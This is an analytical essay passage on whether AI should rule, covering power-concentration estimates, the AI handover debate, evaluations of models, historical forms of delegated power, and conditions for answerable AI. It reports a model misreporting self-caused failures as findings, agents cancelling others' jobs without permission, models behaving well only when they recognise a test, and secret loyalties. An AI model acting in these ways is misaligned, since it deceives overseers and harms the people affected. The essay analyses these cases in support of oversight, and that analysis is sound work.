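All of this treats the AI as the ruler, but the people who control it might rule instead. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controls artificial superintelligence (ASI) would rule, even if engineers solved the alignment problem. In its scenario, DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first ASI, and the head of the project decides to seize power. The AI can defeat troops the president sends to the data centres, and the agency can ignore laws Congress passes. After that, democracy would survive only "by the grace of whoever controls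 ASI".

The author sees two possible ways out. AI progress might be slow enough, and control of AI spread widely enough, that no new system could overpower all copies of the previous one. Alternatively, the AI might itself protect democracy and refuse any order that violated people's liberties. But an AI that refused such orders would also have to refuse attempts to change it, so nobody could fix a mistake in its design. A few people would still decide how to train it, although a law could require them to do it openly and let others audit the process.

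One commenter on the essay objected that the United States already had a weapon of overwhelming power in 1945, and that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, did not take over. The commenter also thought a government would notice and step in first. This is a good reply to the claim that someone would seize power by default, since a person who could seize power may not want to. The comparison with the bomb is weaker, because Oppenheimer needed thousands of people to build and deliver it, and it couldn't have run a police force for him. Another commenter pointed out that there might be many superintelligences rather than one.

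Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Routes that involve a head of government make up more than half of that figure. He thinks the two likeliest are that an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, which he puts at 2–10%, and that a democratic leader joins forces with a leading AI company. He gives routes that involve only the head of a company a lower total, about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could stop the attempt.

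These figures are informed guesses. Torges set a range for each route using his intuition and a simple model based on intuitive estimates, then added the midpoints. Most of the estimates also depend on his belief that one country has about a 70% chance of gaining enough of an edge to dominate the rest. If that chance were 50%, the total would fall from 23% to roughly 16%. The 23% also applies only if both of his assumptions hold. If there were an even chance of that, these routes would add 11 or 12 percentage points to the overall risk.

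Even so, his definition of control matters for the argument about AI rule, because it includes a group that sets the goals of the AI systems that run things and then steps back. That might look to the public like government by an impartial machine, though a handful of people would have chosen its goals. Davidson and colleagues add that an AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so people might not know whom their ruler served.

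Solving the alignment problem would therefore still leave open whose intentions count. If the AI obeys its controllers, people have human rulers again, with the usual greed and ambition but without officials who might refuse an order. If it obeys nobody, its designers have fixed its aims, perhaps permanently. Benevolent AI rule requires an AI that is independent enough to resist a greedy controller but still open to correction when its own aims turn out to be wrong. Nobody knows how to build an AI that is reliably both.

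### Proving theorems and running a country

In some fields, strong evidence supports the claim that AI would know more than human rulers. Bales notes that AI systems already far outperform humans at various games and at predicting the structure of proteins. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) notes that a large number of AI agents worked together to produce OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The equations pose one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which the best human mathematicians had failed to solve.

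AI systems do less well at ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group, gives models tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and grades them as it would an employee. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans, a bias that would make an AI a worse ruler.

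*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how a capable model failed in an earlier round of the tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other models and set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A ministry would make the same mistake if it designed a benefits form that hardly anyone could complete, then concluded from the few applications that hardly anyone was poor.

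A brilliant record in mathematics is weak evidence that an AI would govern well, because most of what a ruler decides is more like Epoch's open-ended tasks. Some government work, such as scheduling trains and calculating pensions, does resemble mathematics, and an AI may soon do it better than any official. A mathematician knows exactly what she has to prove, a computer can check the result, and a failed attempt does little harm. By contrast, a government that wants to reform its prisons has to decide what would count as success, wait years to find out whether the reform worked, and experiment on people who can't get those years back.

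These weaknesses may not last. The leading models in Epoch's October round averaged 65%, and a month later Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test in which agents attempt real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard when the test began, and Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. An objection to AI rule that rests only on the poor judgement of today's models will probably fail, perhaps soon.

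### One agent for everyone

A defender could also argue that a competent AI ruler would coordinate people better than they can coordinate themselves. Paliskara and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They gave AI agents tasks in which several people wanted a share of something limited, and compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents that each served one person. They used up to five models and 77 scenarios, and the single agent generally did better in all four settings, even when the team's agents could message each other.

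In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single agent running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, while teams achieved 30%. Agents in bigger teams often did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted at some point fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In another setting, people shared a meal order or a booking, and one of them had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams, largely because a team member often confirmed the order before reading the message about the request.

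These results favour central control, because countries also have to share out limited hospital beds and money. But in the experiments, teams could catch up without handing everything to one agent. At a simulated clinic with a full calendar, teams running on Opus 5 successfully handled about 70% of urgent patients, while the single agent handled 84%. When every agent on the team received the same three instructions, such as not turning an urgent patient away, the team reached 95%. Those instructions worked more like a good law than a ruler. In the computing task, adding a leader helped teams of four and eight beat the single agent, but not teams of sixteen.

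The experiments also left out most of what makes government difficult. The researchers decided in advance which jobs mattered most or whose request should count, but citizens disagree about these questions. The single agent had nothing to gain by favouring anyone and no power over people outside the task. With some models, agents working in teams cancelled other people's jobs without permission, and those runs usually scored higher. Someone who judged only by the total score would have to approve, but the people whose jobs were cancelled might not.

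### Good behaviour in tests and in power

Evidence about an AI's intentions comes mostly from watching how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains that safety increasingly depends on people's ability to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate what goes wrong. In this respect an AI is a better candidate than any human ruler. Engineers can do something like copying an AI a thousand times and watching what each copy does with a rival who is about to win an election, which nobody could have done with Lee in 1959.

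But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute also reported that models often suspect they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test is evidence of good intentions only if an AI with bad intentions would probably have behaved worse. An AI that wanted power and recognised the test would have a strong reason to behave well until it ended.

A calculation like the earlier one about autocrats with strong records shows how much it matters whether AI systems can recognise a test. Suppose that half of 1,000 AI systems are trustworthy and always pass, while the other 500 are untrustworthy and pass only one time in ten. Then 500 trustworthy systems and 50 untrustworthy ones pass, so a system that passes has a 91% chance of being trustworthy. Now suppose the untrustworthy systems recognise the test nine times out of ten and behave perfectly when they do. Then 450 of them pass because they recognise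 the test, and 5 of the remaining 50 pass anyway. A system that passes now has only a 52% chance of being trustworthy, compared with 50% before the test.

A trustworthy AI might also suspect that a scenario is artificial and behave as it would have anyway, so suspicion doesn't prove that a model is dishonest. But observers can't tell a trustworthy model from a dishonest one just by watching it pass a test. They could try to look inside the model instead, though Rost notes that current methods can pick out individual features of a model's processing without explaining its decisions.

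More realistic tests would help, but they would still leave out the most important case, an AI that people can no longer switch off. An AI being tested is like a promising official whose superiors can still end his career. It may behave well because it cares about people or because it would be switched off otherwise. To find out which, people would have to give it power they couldn't take back, and they could do nothing if it then behaved badly.

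## How much authority an AI could hold, and on what conditions

People could also give an AI some authority while keeping the ability to take it back. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) warns that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. But people could hand over very different amounts of authority, and the objections to dictatorship don't apply equally in every case.

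### From adviser to ruler

Suppose a city has 1,000 empty flats and 20,000 families on its waiting list. The table shows four levels of authority the council could give an AI.

| Role | What the AI does | Who can overrule or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Suggests which families should get flats | A housing officer makes every decision |
| Administrator under orders | Allocates the flats by a points system that the council wrote | Officers can reverse any decision, and the council can change the rules |
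| Delegate with a fixed task | Designs the points system itself, for five years, to meet a goal the council set | A tribunal can hear complaints, and the council can end the arrangement |
| Ruler nobody can remove | Decides who gets flats, how many to build and everything else the city does | Nobody |

An AI can have much more power than its official role suggests. Suppose a council calls its AI an adviser, but a housing officer has to approve 200 of its suggestions in an eight-hour day. She has less than two and a half minutes for each and will rarely be able to disagree, so in practice the AI makes the decisions that families live with.

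Something similar happened in Britain with much simpler software. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Horizon had no authority to punish anyone, but prosecutors and courts trusted its faulty figures, and the accused struggled to get the records that would have exposed the errors.

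An AI administrator that follows its orders will also follow bad ones. Parslow's *The Mechanical Atatürk* describes how a few Turkish thinkers promoted cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a model for administration and for deciding legal cases. They were writing after the 1960 coup, which Atatürk's followers in the courts, bureaucracy and universities saw as a chance to revive his ideal of a centralised, rationally organised state. Atatürk's government had used an emergency law of 1925 to close newspapers, and a perfectly obedient machine would have enforced that law more consistently than any official.

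### Scott Alexander's case for a handover

In October 2026 the American essayist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published *Against Against Handover*, which defended giving AI far more authority than an adviser has. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter essay on the dispute that followed, explains that Alexander separates two views that critics often confuse. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Handoverists want humans to keep putting their own interests first, but think aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

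He treats government as a service that people may automate, as they have automated others. This makes handing government to an AI sound less alarming. Few people think software that times traffic lights makes a city less free, and few would insist on human timing if it caused more crashes. If courts, budgets and policing are services too, anyone who refuses to automate them has to explain why they are different, especially since bad government kills far more people than badly timed traffic lights.

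Governing differs from running traffic lights because drivers already agree on what the lights are for, while governments also have to decide what their services should aim at. Governments can also force people to pay for services they don't want, whereas a householder who dislikes the firm that clears her snow can cancel and hire another. The comparison therefore supports handing authority to an AI only to the extent that people could still replace it.

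Alexander describes five arrangements, from weakest to strongest: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Kemalist" refers to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, whose principles the Turkish army later claimed to guard. A Kemalist AI might likewise leave ordinary politics to humans and step in only to protect basic principles, but such a guardian decides for itself when to step in and how far to go. The Turkish precedent is discouraging. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *The New Sultan*, a biography of Erdoğan, recounts that after the 1980 coup the army arrested 650,000 people and kept parties with less than 10% of the vote out of parliament.

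The next two names suggest an AI in a familiar office (Claude is Anthropic's model) and a group of AIs that decide together. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state prevents violence, theft and fraud and does little else. Even in this limited role, an AI would have to be stronger than every army to be able to stop every war.

The arrangement called God would give an AI no fixed task. If people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, Alexander writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo (2026) quotes this passage in *Handing over humanity* and thinks Alexander favours the idea. Alexander suggests asking the AI to arrange the world as it sees fit. After that, people would have no assurance that it would follow any other instruction.

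A defender of unaccountable AI rule can argue that every limit on a wise ruler does some harm. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. If an AI had a plan that would end the disease, a parliament that took a year to approve it would be responsible for many of those deaths. The argument is strong if people can be certain that the AI is aligned. Without that certainty, they also need the parliament to protect them from a plan that would kill more people than malaria does.

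### Objections to a handover

Teslo doubts that people could ever establish that an AI was benevolent. She also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover to AI, or when most of humanity would get to consent to one. Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, she had found that many people there regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One, who builds AI at a large company, told her he didn't prefer it but saw no other option once superintelligence existed.

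Parekh estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside AI companies holds some version of this view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Her estimate is an impression from conversations, not a survey result. Polls on AI rule suggest that the general public is much more hostile to the idea.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, mainly argues against the resignation that Teslo noticed. In a lecture at Harvard, he said the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree on this "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay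 adapted from the lecture, Ball says these views are his own and not his employer's.

Ball is right that a prediction can't justify a handover. People who believe that nobody can stop something also have less reason to try, so the belief may help make itself true. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi trace today's debate to 1990s science fiction, in which machines suddenly outgrew human control. But a prediction's origin doesn't show whether it is wrong, and competition gives people a real reason to expect a handover. If one company lets an AI change its prices every minute while its rival waits for a weekly meeting, the rival will probably have to copy it or lose customers. A society could hand over many decisions this way without ever choosing to.

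The best-known objection came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He argued that people should never give up legitimate government or the right to decide for themselves, however much safer or more efficient that might be (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He added that this argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, according to a Chinese translation of his post in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026).

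Kant's complaint about paternal government applies as well to a machine as to a king. Kolodny's may not, and objections to a ruler's greed don't, so it is a little too strong to say that the objections to a human ruler apply "word for word" to an AI. Amodei's comparison works best where it concerns what people lose when they can no longer decide for themselves.

Amodei distinguished governing from carrying out a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a program. He was willing to let AI do these tasks with little help. He thought people might need to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, because AI could then advance faster than people could control or adapt to it.

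On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also calls for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new capability threshold. Castro reports that Altman had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta also warned against one.

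A limit on the gap between AI and people would make oversight easier, since Rost's worry was that overseers couldn't judge a mind far beyond their own, but it would also give up part of what makes AI rule attractive. Altman and Brockman, however, describe the limits as "evolving". Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares their proposal's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, because an evolving limit restrains a company only if somebody else decides when to raise it. Downes also notes that the proposal refers to perplexity as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it could deceive an inspector or run a ministry.

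### Do the opponents mean it, and do they have a plan?

Some critics don't believe that the companies oppose a handover. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Amodei's writing reasonably suggests he supports one, and that other leaders at Anthropic have expressed support much more explicitly. Parekh mentions a 2025 interview in which Tom Brown, a co-founder, said he expected a "handoff". In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Despain Zhou (2026) reads Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as describing a future in which AI does everything essential and lovingly looks after people. Critics also cite an old Anthropic slide that pictured a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

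In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) defends Amodei. He found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements, and he doubts that the slide, which he dates to 2023, went through full corporate approval. He also thinks Axios framed the story unfairly, because people already leave some decisions to AI whenever they let it write code. The slide and the interview are weak evidence of Amodei's own opinion, and even a chief executive's sincere opinion is weak evidence of where his company's products will lead.

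Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that nobody can take a truly democratic approach to AI while racing to build machines that replace people, since nobody voted for that race. This criticism applies even if Amodei is sincere. Voters rarely approve a technology before companies build it, so the same argument would also count against the railways. But it is stronger against a technology that its own makers think could escape human control.

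Mowshowitz's main objection is harder to answer. He thinks the opponents of a handover have no workable alternative, because each of their proposals either involves something worse or would soon collapse. Suppose ten countries agree to use AI only as an adviser, and one of them secretly lets it run its army and economy. If that country gains an advantage, the other nine have to do the same or accept its dominance.

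Mowshowitz discusses Boaz Barak's plan to use AI to monitor AI, with aligned systems staying far enough ahead to hold misaligned ones below a dangerous level. Even this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz reports that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. The only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids handing power to AI, and isn't at least as bad as doing so, is not to build superintelligent AI.

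This is a serious objection to the companies, which oppose a handover while building the systems that would make it hard to avoid. But it doesn't show that an AI ruler would have a right to rule. If every alternative were worse, a handover might be justified in Simmons's sense, just as a passenger is justified in jumping from a burning ship. Mowshowitz himself names an alternative, though it would be difficult to enforce. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, has called for the more modest step of giving governments reports on how much the companies have automated their AI development.

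### How people have lent power before

Societies have often given someone great power and got it back. The Roman dictator, the independent central bank and the trustee suggest different ways to do this with an AI.

In the Roman Republic, a consul, one of the two annual heads of government, appointed a dictator for a stated task, which might be to fight a war or just to hold an election. The dictator had to resign when he finished the task, or after six months at the latest. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, won his war and gave up the office after sixteen days. Dictators kept to these terms for about three centuries. While a dictator served, the senate and the other magistrates stayed in place, and his soldiers were citizens who expected to go home. Sulla took the office in 82 BC with an army that had already captured Rome for him, so nobody could have enforced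 a time limit.

A central bank can keep its power for much longer because the task is narrow and the public can see the results. Since 1997 the British government has set an inflation target, now 2%, and the Bank of England has chosen the interest rates to reach it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter. The Bank publishes its votes, and members of parliament question its officials. In extreme circumstances the government can take back control of interest rates for a limited time, with Parliament's approval.

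These checks rely mostly on explanation. When inflation reached 11% in 2022, the governor wrote his letters and kept his job. That may have been fair, since war had driven up energy prices, but it shows that an expert body can miss its target badly without anyone losing office. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that politicians should delegate only where the goal is clear and the public's preferences are settled, and should keep the big choices about who gains and who loses. By that test, an AI might set interest rates, but it shouldn't decide how to divide a budget between pensions and schools.

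Trust law deals most directly with good intentions. A trustee manages property for someone else's benefit, must keep accounts, and may not profit from the position without permission. In an English case of 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court did not find that he had cheated, but it made him give up the lease because trustees who could keep such leases would have little reason to try hard to renew them for the child. A similar rule could stop an AI from favouring its maker or enlarging its own role.

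Trusteeship gives only limited support to benevolent rule without consent. Someone can set up a trust for a child who never agreed to it. But English law has held since 1841 that beneficiaries who are all competent adults, and who together own the whole benefit, can agree to end the trust and take the property, even if the trustee would manage it better. A whole country could never agree unanimously, so a political version would need something like a majority vote. The principle is still an answer to the claim that a ruler may keep power because people would do worse without him.

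### Five conditions for an answerable AI

These examples suggest five conditions that would keep an AI's authority answerable. The city's flats show what each would require.

1. **Limited scope.** Somebody other than the AI writes down its task and settles disputes about what falls outside it. The AI may choose between families on the waiting list, but it may not decide to evict tenants because that would free more flats.
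2. **Reasons people can check.** Outsiders need the rules the AI applies and records it doesn't control. An auditor could change only the surname on an application, for example, and see whether the family moved down the list. That would reveal some kinds of unfairness even if nobody could follow everything the AI did.
3. **Appeal.** A family can take its case to someone who has the time and power to reverse the decision and doesn't rely on the same AI. If 2% of the 20,000 families appealed, the city would need to pay for 400 hearings.
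4. **Expiry.** The AI's authority ends on a set date unless people renew it. Suppose the council is split ten to ten. If it needs a majority to remove the AI, the AI stays. If it needs a majority to renew it, the AI goes.
5. **Removal by people able to carry it out.** The council needs control of the machines and enough staff who still know how to allocate flats. It could check this by switching the AI off for a week every year.

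The conditions limit how much harm a bad AI can do before people stop it. They also cost money and would sometimes replace a good decision by the AI with a worse one by a person, which a defender of Alexander's strongest proposal would call waste. The protection justifies some loss, but how much depends on the stakes, so an AI that sets a street-cleaning timetable needs much weaker conditions than one with the power to imprison people.

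The five conditions also make only the AI answerable, not whoever grants its authority. If a dictator used an AI that met all five, but he alone could renew its authority, his subjects would be no freer. The AI's authority would be no more legitimate than his own, because it came from him.

### Diella, Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI called Diella would join his cabinet and take charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He promised it would make tenders completely free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. A week after the announcement, it appeared on a screen in parliament as a woman in traditional dress, and opposition members protested.

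Diella did not legally become a minister. The president's decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", so a human still held the office's powers. Despite the title, Diella's role was closer to that of an adviser or an administrator. The reverse happens with the housing officer who approves whatever the AI suggests, because the AI then has more power than its formal role implies.

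Diella's task was narrow, and Albania already had a commission to hear complaints from companies that lost tenders. But when Prime Minister Rama announced the appointment, the government did not explain how humans would oversee Diella or stop someone from manipulating it, and it set no end date for the role. Diella was easy to remove, but the power to do so belonged to Rama, whose government was awarding the contracts.

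The greater danger was therefore that people could use Diella as cover. In December 2025 Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors had the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Even if the suspicion is unfounded, an AI that never takes bribes can't keep procurement honest if the people who run it take them, and a losing bidder may find it harder to accuse a machine than an official.

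### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids the model to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Anthropic reasons that people who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. It therefore asks Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they use it openly.

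Anthropic also tells Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee, correct or shut down AI. Claude may object or refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape. Anthropic is trying to build an AI that resists a power-hungry controller and still accepts correction. But a controller who can't persuade Claude to help with a coup might retrain it until it agrees.

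OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, rely more on limits to each task. In the late 2025 versions, OpenAI tells its models not to pursue goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering money, data or computing power. A model working on its own should stay within an agreed scope that covers what it may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop unless someone approves more time. OpenAI also says that humanity should control how AI is used, and rules out using its models to erode people's participation in civic life.

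OpenAI's limits on scope and time closely match two of the five conditions. Both companies publish their rules, so outsiders can compare a model's conduct with them. But each company writes, interprets and can change its own rules, and the public can't appeal against the rules or vote the company out. A written rule also doesn't prove that a model will follow it, especially if the model can tell when someone is testing it.

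The rules mainly concern seizures of power and give less guidance on a parliament that lawfully votes to put an AI in charge. Anthropic comes closest to addressing this case. It urges extreme caution about giving AI high-stakes power that nobody can revoke, and wants to avoid such decisions for now where possible. This is advice to people as much as a rule for Claude, and a government could ignore it.

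### Where the comparison with dictatorship begins

An AI with delegated authority starts to resemble a dictator when nobody can remove it, because its power is then absolute. Making binding decisions isn't enough, since tax offices and central banks do that too. Most people would accept an AI that calculated pensions if its mistakes were easy to correct.

Dictatorship can begin earlier for some people than for others. Lee Kuan Yew faced elections, but he had something close to absolute power over the people he detained. Similarly, if a parliament could dismiss an AI but no court could review its detentions, the AI would be very like a dictator to its prisoners, even though it would be a delegate to most citizens.

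An AI that rarely used its power could also cross the line. If nobody could dismiss a Kemalist AI or a Night Watchman, people would keep their ordinary freedoms only as long as it chose not to intervene. Pettit would say it dominated them, while Kramer and Carter would first ask how likely it was to interfere. The arrangement called God crosses the line by design. President Claude would not be a dictator if it had to win fair elections and would leave office when it lost.

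Locke argued that a legislature can't transfer its power to make laws to anyone else, because it holds that power only on the people's behalf. By that standard, a parliament could assign an AI a task but could not make it a permanent ruler. Parliament might still make the AI a permanent ruler in practice, without ever voting to do so, by renewing its task every five years while the officials who could have replaced it retire.
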